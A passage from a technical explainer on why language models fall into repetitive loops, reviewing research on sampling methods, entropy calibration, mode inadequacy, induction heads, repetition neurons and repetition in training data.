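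Min-p is no better than nucleus sampling at leaving an established loop. Once the repeating token's probability is above about 0.91, no other token can reach min-p's cutoff of a tenth of that probability, so the sampler can only choose the repeating token. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 reaches the same point at 0.90.

*Turning Up the Heat* reported that min-p gave better quality and diversity than other samplers, and reviewers for ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, gave the paper the 18th highest score of all submissions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and reached the opposite conclusion. The original analysis had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling with temperature alone. Using the full data for the high-diversity setting, they ran 12 comparisons of min-p with the two other samplers. Min-p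 was significantly better in five of them at the usual threshold, but in only one after correction for the number of tests.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study and wrote that it reinforced their findings. But Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from the same scores that min-p was ahead mainly at high temperatures, where every sampler did worse than it could have at a lower temperature.

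On mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues tested each sampling method at 31 temperatures and six truncation settings on nine models, in both pretrained and tuned versions. Min-p performed about as well as the other samplers when each was given the same number of settings. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the prompts, a rerun put min-p ahead on 2 of 12 models. The critique seems to deserve more weight than the original claim because it uses the original data and a much larger search. Neither side is arguing about loops, though, since the danger at the high temperatures where min-p might help is incoherence.

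### Does sampled text become more predictable as it goes on?

If a model steered towards predictable text, the effect should be clearest in long samples, because each choice would lead to more predictable text and allow further steering. The test requires sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities, because truncation can itself make text more or less predictable as it goes on.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared four models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on human text and on their own long samples. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own samples. The other three models, two of which had older designs, also had higher perplexity on their own samples, with increases from 28.1 to 34.7, from 29.8 to 49.4 and from 58.3 to 93.1. The entropy of the next word rose quickly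 as the samples got longer.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on much larger models. They call a model calibrated if its entropy over its own text equals its average surprisal on human text, as it would if its probabilities were accurate. They tested 19 pretrained models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia), with about half a billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of human writing and had it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The writing came from Wikipedia articles, short stories from an online forum, and solutions to programming contests, with 5,000 examples of each.

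Surprisal on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end. Entropy on the models' own continuations started near that level and rose. This is the opposite of what the preference predicts, and it happened in both large and small models.

Cao and colleagues fitted a power law relating the gap between the two curves to model size. For the two prose collections the exponent was around −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap only about 11% smaller. For code it was around −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halves the gap. The gap shrank somewhat faster with size in the two newer model families, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. In the two older families, it hardly shrank on prose.

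Their explanation starts from rare words. In most human writing, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so even a huge training set contains many words only once. They imagine a simple model that writes normally until it produces a token it saw once in training, and then stops writing normally. If the chance of that is one in a thousand at each step, 39% of texts will have gone wrong by the 500th token, so average entropy rises with length.

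When frequency is proportional to 1 divided by the rank to the power a, the chance of producing such a token varies with the number of training examples, m, as m^(1/a − 1). For a = 1 the exponent is 0, and more data doesn't help. The researchers measured a at 0.92 for the Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for code, so the predicted exponents are 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33. These are fairly close to the measured exponents, although, as the researchers say, three collections are too few to establish the relationship.

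Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) present apparent evidence on the other side in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of options at each step, and found that it usually falls as a text gets longer, in pretrained models too. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. When they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones, the branching factor rose sharply and then generally fell again. They conclude that the text a model has already generated narrows its options for what comes next.

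However, their main experiments used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and calculated entropy from the truncated distribution. They describe this setting as mild, but it removes the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues say cause the rise. Truncation is the obvious possible explanation for the disagreement between the two studies, though their prompts also differed. The recovery after random tokens doesn't require a preference either, because nobody can predict what follows gibberish, and each sensible word written afterwards gives the network more context for predicting the next one.

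The upward drift rules out a strong preference in these pretrained models, at least on average. A preference with b = 0.1 would be hard to miss, since it cut later surprisal by about two-thirds in the earlier example. But accumulating errors could easily hide a preference with b = 0.01.

An average can also hide a minority of texts with the opposite tendency. Cao and colleagues show some of the lowest-entropy samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, including a numbered list of tropical storms and what looks like an encyclopedia entry for an episode of *The Office*. They describe such samples as either repetitive or copied from the training data. But people also write lists and copy text, so these samples would count as evidence only if they were more common in the model's output than in human writing.

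### A repair that resembles the preference

Truncation lowers entropy at a price. It makes the model's distribution worse at covering what people actually write, so surprisal on human text goes up. Cao and colleagues asked whether it is possible to lower entropy without paying this price, and proved that in principle it is. Their method changes each token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be:

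adjusted(token) ∝ p(token)^(1 + α) × exp(−α × H)

Here p is the original model's probability, H is the entropy, in nats (1.44 bits each), of everything that would follow the token, and α sets the strength. The first factor acts like a lower temperature. The second factor is the preference formula, with b = 0.69 × α per bit. At the fork between predictable branch A and difficult branch B, setting α to 0.1 raises the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.42.

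Adding a preference for predictable text can improve these models' predictions of human text because the models are inaccurate. If they give too much probability to tokens that lead to chaos, the preference corrects the error. Adding a preference to an accurate model would always make its predictions worse. The procedure chooses the α that gives the lowest surprisal on human text, and it can always choose α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, so the result can't be worse than the original.

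The choice of α could also show whether a network already favours predictable continuations more than human writers do. If it does, the best α would be negative, to push the network the other way. Running the full procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every position and every candidate token. Braverman and colleagues had earlier proposed a version that takes less computation because it looks only one token ahead. When they calibrated an LSTM, an older type of network, the perplexity of its generated text fell by around 20 points. The correction pushed the LSTM towards predictable text, which suggests that it had not favoured such text more than human writers do.

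Cao and colleagues also derive the formula from reinforcement learning. They imagine an agent whose reward for a text is the original model's log-probability for it, minus a penalty for straying from that model. The formula therefore describes both an agent with the explicit goal of writing text to which the original model assigns high probability and a pretrained model whose errors an engineer has corrected. We can't tell from the formula alone which of the two we are looking at.

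### Tuned models are different

The results change after instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues gave tuned models the same passages to continue and found that tuning usually lowered entropy and raised surprisal on human text, as a lower temperature does. In the largest models, entropy fell too low, so their own text was more predictable to them than human text was. Llama 3 was an exception. Tuning seemed to increase its error, which the researchers suspect came from a fault in how they had set up its tokens.

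Yang and colleagues found a larger effect with chat-style prompts. Tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their pretrained versions, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2, which leaves a decoder few likely words to choose from. On science and engineering questions, turning off truncation and raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 cut the pretrained Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78% to 63.5%, but the tuned version's only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Smaller tuned models were less robust, and one with 8 billion parameters lost a fifth of its score.

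The preference formula predicts that tuned models will write text that is too predictable under plain sampling, so evidence that pretrained models aren't at fault doesn't settle the question for tuned ones. Measurements taken after successive stages of training offer a clue to the cause. In one publicly released series of models, Yang and colleagues found that instruction tuning cut the branching factor in story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference alignment then lowered it only to about 2.17. Instruction tuning also caused most of the drop in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, but preference alignment caused more of it in the 13-billion-parameter version.

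Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction on fixed text, so it doesn't reward the model for making later tokens easier to predict. If most of the drop happens during instruction tuning, the more likely cause is that the example responses are alike and the model has learned their narrow style.

In a further experiment, which is harder to interpret, Yang and colleagues had the pretrained Llama-3-70B write responses, but a small tuned model supplied the next word whenever the large model gave no word a high probability. Most of these insertions came early in the response, and the large model's branching factor soon dropped towards that of a tuned model. The researchers suggest that tuning mainly teaches a model to open with stock words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the pretrained model could already write.

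Described that way, tuning favours tokens that lead to predictable text. But the preference hypothesis also requires that "Sure" gained probability because the text after it is predictable. It could equally have gained probability because the people who wrote and rated the example responses liked helpful openings, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

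## Why is the most probable text so often repetitive?

Greedy decoding and beam search both look for the most probable text, and both produce loops that plain sampling from the same pretrained network almost never produces. The network was trained on human writing, yet it gives its highest probability to text few humans would write. Part of the explanation is that the most probable outcome of any long random process, such as tossing a biased coin many times, is usually nothing like a typical one.

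### A hundred flips of a biased coin

Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and somebody flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every flip. Its probability is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, or about 5.9 × 10^−30. All heads is therefore 1.5^40, or about 11 million, times likelier than that one mixed sequence.

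Yet practically nobody would ever see 100 heads, which would take, on average, 15 billion trillion sets of 100 flips. Only one sequence is all heads, while about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences contain exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of 8%. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads account for about 97%.

Statisticians call the most probable outcome the mode. The outcomes that turn up in practice belong to the typical set, where the average surprisal is close to the entropy. For this coin, heads has a surprisal of 0.74 bits, tails has 1.32, and the entropy is 0.97. A sequence of 100 flips with 60 heads averages 0.97 bits per flip, while a sequence of 100 heads averages 0.74. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same coin to explain why the most probable text may be a poor guide to what a language model has learned.

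A greedy decoder applied to this coin would repeat heads forever, even though the coin has no memory or goal and the probabilities are exactly right.

Human writing is full of small departures from the expected word, such as a name, an odd detail or a change of subject. Each particular departure is unlikely, but a page without any is also rare. A decoder that searches for the most probable page leaves them all out, so the result is bland. *Interpretation Errors* (Holtzman, 2023), a dissertation that revisits the work on degeneration, attributes the problem to people treating probability as if it meant correctness. In their lecture slides, *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, Aziz and Eikema (2025) similarly say that a model predicts "what is possible, not ... what ought to be", and that the decoding algorithm produces the response.

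### When the most probable translation is empty

Machine translation provided some of the clearest early evidence, because researchers found a way to compute the most probable translation exactly instead of approximating it with beam search. Every added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation becomes less probable as it grows. A program can therefore abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one it has found. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used this shortcut to search all possible German translations of 2,169 English sentences.

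For 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens, the model's most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Ordinary beam search scored 30.3. Beam search is also meant to find the most probable translation, but it did well because it missed it for 57.7% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model had a serious fault.

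In a later study, a translation model given a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand assigned the empty string a probability of about 1 in 2,700, higher than the roughly 1 in 15,000 it assigned to "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The model can express the same news in a great many ways, and each wording gets a small share of the probability. Any one of them can therefore be less probable than the empty string, which can be written in only one way.

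Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the most probable translation rather than the model itself. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence. The samples were close to human translations in length, choice of words and word order, while beam search produced text that was usually too short and used words in different proportions. The empty string appeared among the samples for 7% to 29% of the sentences held out from training, depending on the languages, and for those sentences it appeared only about 1.2 times in 1,000. The beam search output was often rare too. When the Sinhala and Nepali systems translated new kinds of text, it was among the 1,000 samples for fewer than one sentence in ten.

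A typical sample was still a worse translation than the beam search output. On METEOR, another score for similarity to a human translation, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets and beam search averaged 28.6. Eikema and Aziz therefore tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses the whole distribution. It draws 30 samples and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. It doesn't pick an empty translation, because that resembles none of the others. This method averaged 28.8, about the same as beam search, without searching for the most probable text.

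### Could bad training data be responsible?

Eikema and Aziz call the mode, the single most probable output, "essentially arbitrary" because it has so little of the total probability. That can't be the full explanation, since an arbitrary mode would not be the empty string for half the sentences. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on using pretrained models, accepts their point that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but examines what makes the modes bad.

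One answer is contaminated training data. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even with a perfect model, a tiny amount of contamination can make the mode, the most probable output, a bad one. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A bad output becomes the mode only if that fraction exceeds one third. A scientific paper, however, might have 2^100 equally good abstracts. Each then has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, so with 10 bad outputs again, a bad one becomes the mode if contamination exceeds 8 × 10^−30. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model gives each bad output a far higher probability than any good abstract, although sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion attempts.

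The opposite kind of error harms sampling instead. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sample from a perfect model of these stories has ten misspellings on average, and only about 0.003% of samples have none. The most probable story has no misspellings, because the correct spelling is the most likely choice for every word. Searching for the most probable text can therefore help when the errors are many and varied, but not when they are few and uniform.

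Their theory predicts that modes are worst where good answers are most diverse, and their measurements mostly agree. They computed exact modes for the pretrained model LLaMA-7B on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of them, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. Two versions tuned on complete responses had empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of the instructions. Some of the nonempty modes copied the prompt.

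When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of the output in advance, the most probable text was nearly always fluent, both for a translation model and for a GPT-2 model trained on short stories. They had thought that ruling out the empty string might reveal repetition, but it did not. Stahlberg and Byrne had found something similar. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search did slightly better than beam search. But exact search is so slow that Yoshida and colleagues had to stop at 12 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop.

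Nobody has settled the wider argument. In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) writes that existing explanations contradict each other and none is complete. Eikema attributes the problem to models having to generalise to contexts they have never seen, and thinks the mode, or most probable text, can be good but shouldn't be expected to be.

### Choosing words that carry a typical amount of information

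If text becomes repetitive because its words are too predictable, a decoder could aim for words of ordinary predictability instead. Meister and colleagues took this idea from research on speech. People trying to communicate efficiently have reason to avoid words that carry almost no information, which waste time, and words that carry a great deal, which listeners may miss. Linguists call this theory uniform information density. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster, which supports a version of the theory.

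Meister and colleagues hypothesise that each word in natural text has a surprisal close to the entropy at that point. In human writing, they found that the difference between the two was concentrated around zero. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) relates this difference to people's ratings of stories and summaries. Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) report in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* that human-like text stays within a narrow band of entropy and that leaving the band correlates with degeneration, but the correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

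Locally typical sampling applies the hypothesis one token at a time. It gives every token a distance from the entropy H of the next-token distribution:

distance(token) = | −log₂ p(token) − H |

The decoder keeps the tokens with the smallest distances until their combined probability reaches a threshold τ, then rescales their probabilities and draws one of these tokens, as nucleus sampling does.

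If 1,000 rare tokens equally share the last 0.10 of probability in the earlier distribution for the word after "She opened the", the distribution's entropy is 3.10 bits.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal, in bits | Distance from entropy | Probability after truncation, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.78 | 0 |
| box | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0 |
| letter | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
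| window | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| each rare token | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 10.19 | 0 |

With τ = 0.2, the decoder keeps "window" and then "letter", which brings the total probability to 0.25. It discards "door", the most probable token, which top-k and nucleus sampling always keep. With τ = 0.95, the decoder keeps all four words and half of the rare tokens, as nucleus sampling would.

The measured gains are modest. Meister and colleagues had a GPT-2 Large model fine-tuned on stories write from prompts. They measured repetition as the share of tokens that had already appeared in the previous 16, 32 or 128 tokens, averaged across the three window sizes. Because human text also reuses words, the target is the score of human text rather than zero.

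| Decoder | Repetition score | Human rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28 | 4.12 |
| Plain sampling | 0.26 | 4.13 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.35 | 4.09 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.30 | 4.13 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 0.35 | 4.13 |
| Mirostat | 0.34 | 4.12 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 4.15 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 0.31 | 4.13 |

Locally typical sampling repeated less than top-k sampling and Mirostat, but no less than nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. The ratings have standard errors of 0.02, so they hardly separate the methods. On MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text, the setting that raters liked best scored lowest, at 0.78 compared with 0.96 for τ = 0.95. For news summaries, raters slightly preferred beam search. The clearest advantage of locally typical sampling was that its repetition score stayed near the human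 level for most values of τ, whereas low values of k or p raised the score considerably.

This decoder also wouldn't help in an established loop. If the repeating token has a probability of 0.96 and 40 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.46 bits. The repeating token's surprisal of 0.06 bits is much closer to that than the others' 9.97, so the decoder keeps only the repeating token at any threshold up to 0.96. Every token in the loop then counts as locally typical. Meister and colleagues suggest that a phrase becomes more probable with each repetition because it conveys less information each time. But a more probable phrase conveys less information by definition, so this doesn't explain why the network assigns the phrase a higher probability.

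### Why a deterministic decoder must eventually cycle

If a language model has a finite context window and a deterministic decoder, such as greedy decoding, its text must eventually repeat in an endless loop, unless the model ends it first. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of T tokens and can see only the latest K tokens. Once this window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. There are T^K possible full windows, so among any T^K + 1 successive windows, at least one must occur twice. The decoder picks the same next token both times, which makes the following window the same too, and so the text keeps repeating.

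The proof needs no assumption about what the network has learned. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) also treat language models as systems that move among a finite number of states. Plain sampling can't produce a permanent cycle, because every token has some probability of being chosen and the text can always leave. They prove that the model settles into a fixed long-run distribution over windows, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

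Temperature affects how quickly a model reaches its long-run distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a sequence of zeros and ones, with a window of three digits and 14 possible states. The model reached its long-run distribution in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had still not reached it after a million steps. Low temperature made it much harder for the model to move between states, even though sampling was still random.

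But real models have far too many states for the proof to explain the loops people see. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has around 10^9632 possible one-token moves between states. Even if each state led to an effectively random next one, the first repeated state would typically take something like 10^4800 tokens to appear.

The proof from the finite number of states also can't explain short loops that begin before the window is full. Until then, every step makes the text longer, so no state can recur. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens, but in the Hugging Face example about walking a dog, the model was repeating itself within 40 tokens. Its input at the start of each new copy was a different, longer text that contained all the earlier copies, yet it still produced the same tokens.

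### Why is bland text a loop?

Loops look inevitable in the coin example because the flips are independent. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, point out that a language model that ignored context would behave the same way. Greedy decoding would write "the" over and over, the most probable complete text would be empty, and random samples would be incoherent. Real networks do use context, and writers rarely repeat a sentence they have just finished, so an accurate model should give such repetition a low probability.

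Riley and Chiang tested how much repetition depends on how freely a task lets a model choose its output. They trained models to translate German and Chinese into English, varying only how much of each source sentence they kept, from 100% of its length to none. The models still had to produce the full English sentence, so those given less of the source had to guess more.

With the full source, beam search correctly translated a sentence comparing the life expectancy of a child born in New Delhi today with that of the world's richest man a century ago. With 30% of the source, the translation ended by repeating "a new world". With 10%, it consisted of "a child" eight times, separated by commas. Across the test set, repetition increased steadily as the models saw less of the source. But however much they saw, 1,000 random samples per sentence had almost exactly as much repetition as human translations.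 If the networks had a bias toward predictable text, it should have affected the samples too.

Something about open-ended tasks besides their higher entropy must cause the loops. Riley and Chiang tested whether models repeat themselves because having less information flattens their distribution, which makes the most probable text less representative. They used label smoothing, a training method that gives every wrong token a small share of the credit and so flattens the distribution without making the task more open-ended. Entropy rose considerably, but repetition hardly changed. The experiment did not identify what else causes the loops.

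In principle, a loop could be the most probable long text even in an accurate model. Suppose that one writer in a million repeats the last sentence and then keeps repeating it, as in a song or a broken web page. Starting the loop adds about 20 bits of surprisal, and continuing it adds almost none. Continuing instead with 100 tokens of very bland prose, at 1 bit each, would add 100 bits. An exact search for the most probable text of that length would return the loop, just as it returns other rare but uniform contamination.

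Greedy decoding can't find loops in this way because it never compares whole texts. It repeats a sentence only if, at every step, the next word of the copy is the most probable next word according to the network. Yet greedy decoding looped far more often than beam search in Holtzman and colleagues' measurements, and Riley and Chiang also found less repetition with wider beams. Wider beams tend to produce shorter texts, which may explain some of the difference, but the search for the most probable whole text seems unlikely to be the main cause of repetition, since loops were more common with less searching.

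Riley and Chiang suggest that their networks may not be sensitive enough to context. This could explain why a second copy begins, since the words that start one sentence are often good candidates to start the next. But it doesn't fit the way the probability of the phrase then rises with each copy. By that point the network is responding strongly to the context, though a human writer would become less likely to repeat the phrase.

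## Why does each repetition make the next one more likely?

Xu and colleagues measured how repetition changes a network's probabilities. They gave the network that generated the crater passage a sentence repeated up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They supplied all the text themselves, so the results don't depend on a decoder.

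They used three sets of 1,000 sentences: one from Wikipedia articles outside the training set, one from books, and one of nonsense made of randomly picked tokens, such as "backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine". For each copy of a sentence, they calculated the average probability of its tokens (TP) and the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy (IP). They also calculated the share of tokens that were both more probable than in the first copy and the most probable choice at their position (WR). Greedy decoding would copy these tokens.

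In all three sets, over 90% of the tokens had a higher probability in the second copy than in the first. All three measures kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. This self-reinforcement happened even with nonsense, but the measures rose faster for real sentences and reached high values after only a few copies. Repetition generally reinforced a sentence more strongly if it was more probable at the start, and greedy decoding produces such high-probability sentences. Sampled sentences start out less probable, which Xu and colleagues suggest is one reason why sampling leads to fewer loops.

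The 0.02% rate of directly repeated sentences in Wikitext-103 is not a fair comparison, though, because it measures how often writers repeat a whole sentence, while at most positions in the experiment a copy had already begun. After "I love oranges. I love", a careful reader would also think "oranges" more likely than it was the first time. IP also includes increases of any size. The measurements therefore show that the network responds to repetition, but not how much of that response is a mistake.

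### How a network copies

Researchers have traced much of this copying to induction heads, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A head is one of the many small units in each layer that look up information at earlier positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the mechanism with a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael".

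1. When the network first reads "Jordan", a head in an early layer looks one position back. It adds to the results stored at "Jordan" the information that "Michael" came just before.
2. When "Michael" appears again, an induction head in a later layer searches the earlier positions for one that followed "Michael", and finds "Jordan".
3. The induction head reads the token at that position and raises its probability as the next token.

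This is usually the right prediction, since the next "Michael" in a text that has mentioned Michael Jordan probably refers to him again and not to Michael Jackson. The mechanism matches tokens regardless of meaning, so it also works on nonsense. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes it as induction from the text at hand instead of from the training data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, disabling induction heads in small models damages their ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

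One reason more copies should have a stronger effect is that a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so additional matches leave less attention for the text before the loop. Suppose a loop begins after 80 tokens of other text, the repeated sentence has ten tokens, and a matching position gets 20 times as much attention as a non-matching one. With one earlier copy, the match gets 20 / (20 + 80 + 9), or 18% of the attention. With ten earlier copies, the ten matches get 200 / (200 + 80 + 90), or 54%, and they all point to the same next token. However long the loop continues, their share can't exceed 20/29, or 69%. This toy calculation leaves out most of a real network, but it produces a rising curve with a ceiling, like the ones Xu and colleagues measured.

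Other heads copy too. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers removed heads one at a time, starting with those that seemed to copy least. The model's copying declined steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly every head contributes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. A remedy that blocked only exact copying might therefore let the model repeat the same content in new words.

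### People and GPT-2 on the same repeated text

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared GPT-2 with 100 people on five passages from spoken stories. Each passage ran two to four times in a row. Participants saw one word at a time, and roughly every 13 words they had ten seconds to type the next one. They knew the text would repeat, but not where.

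People and GPT-2 tended to predict the same words correctly the first time they went through one 65-word passage, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 the second time and 0.05 the third. People improved a little with each presentation, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after one.

GPT-2's predictions were right, though, because the passage did repeat. The best guess at every point was the word that had come there before, and people missed it because they couldn't remember it. The experiment shows that GPT-2 retains exact wording better than people do, not that it overestimates how often text repeats.

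Vaidya and colleagues then examined the network's attention and found heads with the induction pattern from the sixth of its twelve layers onwards. In the second copy of the 65-word passage, these heads attended to the word 64 positions back, which was the one that had followed the current word in the first copy. In the third copy, they attended to both earlier copies.

To make GPT-2 more like a person, researchers weakened attention to distant words in the sixth layer, using a formula for how human memory fades, and tuned it on people's answers to one passage. On the other passages, the correlation with people rose by about 0.2 for repeated text. But the model's perplexity on ordinary stories, which contained no added repetition, rose by more than 40%. The same change in the ninth layer raised perplexity by only about 15%. Some of GPT-2's ability to predict normal text therefore depends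 on exact recall of distant words. The change made GPT-2 more like people whichever layer it was applied to, including layers below the induction heads, so these heads may not explain the whole difference between GPT-2 and people.

### Neurons and features that respond to loops

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied loops that models had produced themselves. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. A neuron is a single value that a layer calculates at each token. For each neuron, they compared the average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with that in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the loop went on.

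When Hiraoka and Inui set these neurons to zero from the start of the second copy, up to 25% of the loops disappeared, or 35% with the best settings. Making the neurons more active caused loops in texts that had none. Doing the same to random neurons also caused many loops, but fewer. In one example, the researchers raised the activity while the model was writing about sink drains. The model finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from before the change. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons encourage copying and don't simply favour words that are easy to repeat.

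Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method on three models in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. They amplified features and labelled those that made the output repetitive as "repetition features". Amplifying these features again produced repetition, which is unsurprising because they were selected for that effect.

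Switching the features off is a better test. On questions that ask for lists, this lowered GPT-2's repetition score from 0.37 to 0.19 in one layer. On simple factual questions, the score started at only 0.18 and hardly changed.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this circularity by studying spontaneous loops and comparing the same token at its first and last appearance. The features that grew most between the two stayed near zero in normal responses and rose sharply when a loop began. Suppressing these features in Qwen3-8B reduced repetition, and amplifying them caused it.

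Deng and colleagues found that the features involved in loops were also highly active during harmless repetition, such as when a user asked the model to repeat a request or when the model restated the options in a multiple-choice question. They had assumed the features would be different. Training the model to suppress these features might have damaged useful copying, so they instead amplified them to generate looping responses, which served as bad examples in reinforcement learning. Loops became much rarer in three models of different sizes, with mixed effects on other benchmarks. A network can apparently learn when not to copy, even though the same features are active in loops and in useful copying.

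### Two routes into the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether loops always have the same cause. They cut 16,000 human sentences to their first 50 characters and had the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model continue them with greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop 82% of the time. For each loop, they made an artificial prompt containing only the repeated phrase, twice in a row. The human and artificial prompts produced identical loops, so the researchers could compare what happened inside the network in each case.

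The network gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start after the natural openings, but after the artificial prompts the probability began much lower and jumped at about the second cycle. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because an artificial prompt presents the phrase without the text that originally led to it, so the phrase is bound to be harder to predict at first.

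The attention heads also behaved differently in the two cases. After an artificial prompt, a few heads strongly promoted the loop, most did little, and some promoted tokens that would have ended it. After a natural opening, most heads promoted the loop to some degree and none strongly counteracted it. Two heads were important in both cases, but in the natural loops they peaked only at the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than the copying mechanism starts a natural loop, and that a couple of copies in the text then trigger that mechanism as well.

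Nucleus sampling affected the two kinds of loop differently when the input already contained several copies of the repeated text. With artificial prompts, the model usually kept repeating the same phrase, even at high p, while with natural openings it still repeated itself but often with different words. Mahaut and Franzon counted a text as repetitive after a single repeat. Holtzman and colleagues, who found low rates of repetition with sampling, used a much stricter standard.

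They also tested Pythia models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest model relied on the same two heads for both kinds of prompt. The results for the largest model are less certain because they had to run it at reduced numerical precision. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the natural kind of loop as a fallback that develops very early in training, in which attention collapses onto tokens such as line breaks. If that is right, an account based only on induction heads leaves out the way many loops begin.

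### Repetition in the training text

One possible source of the network's copying is the language itself. In 2021 Fu and colleagues attributed repetition to words with a high inflow. A word's inflow is the sum of the probabilities with which every other word leads to it. If "of" leads to "the" with probability 0.3 and "in" leads to it with probability 0.25, those two words alone give "the" an inflow of 0.55. Text keeps returning to such a word, and each return is another chance to repeat what followed last time. Their analysis treats a language model as if each word depended only on the one before it, but Xu and colleagues object that real networks respond to repetition over much longer stretches.

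Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that the important factor is repetition in the training text, and that high-inflow words only seem important because so many of them repeat. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that are duplicates. When they tested Fu and colleagues' remedy, which merges high-inflow pairs of words into single tokens, the share in greedy output fell from 47% to 42%. Merging only the pairs that repeated within a sentence, which involved about a quarter as many words, lowered it to 44%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52%.

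Vera Zúñiga also found little support for inflow. The token where a model's paths most often ended had a very high inflow in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, but common words naturally have a high inflow. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the end token stood out in only one model.

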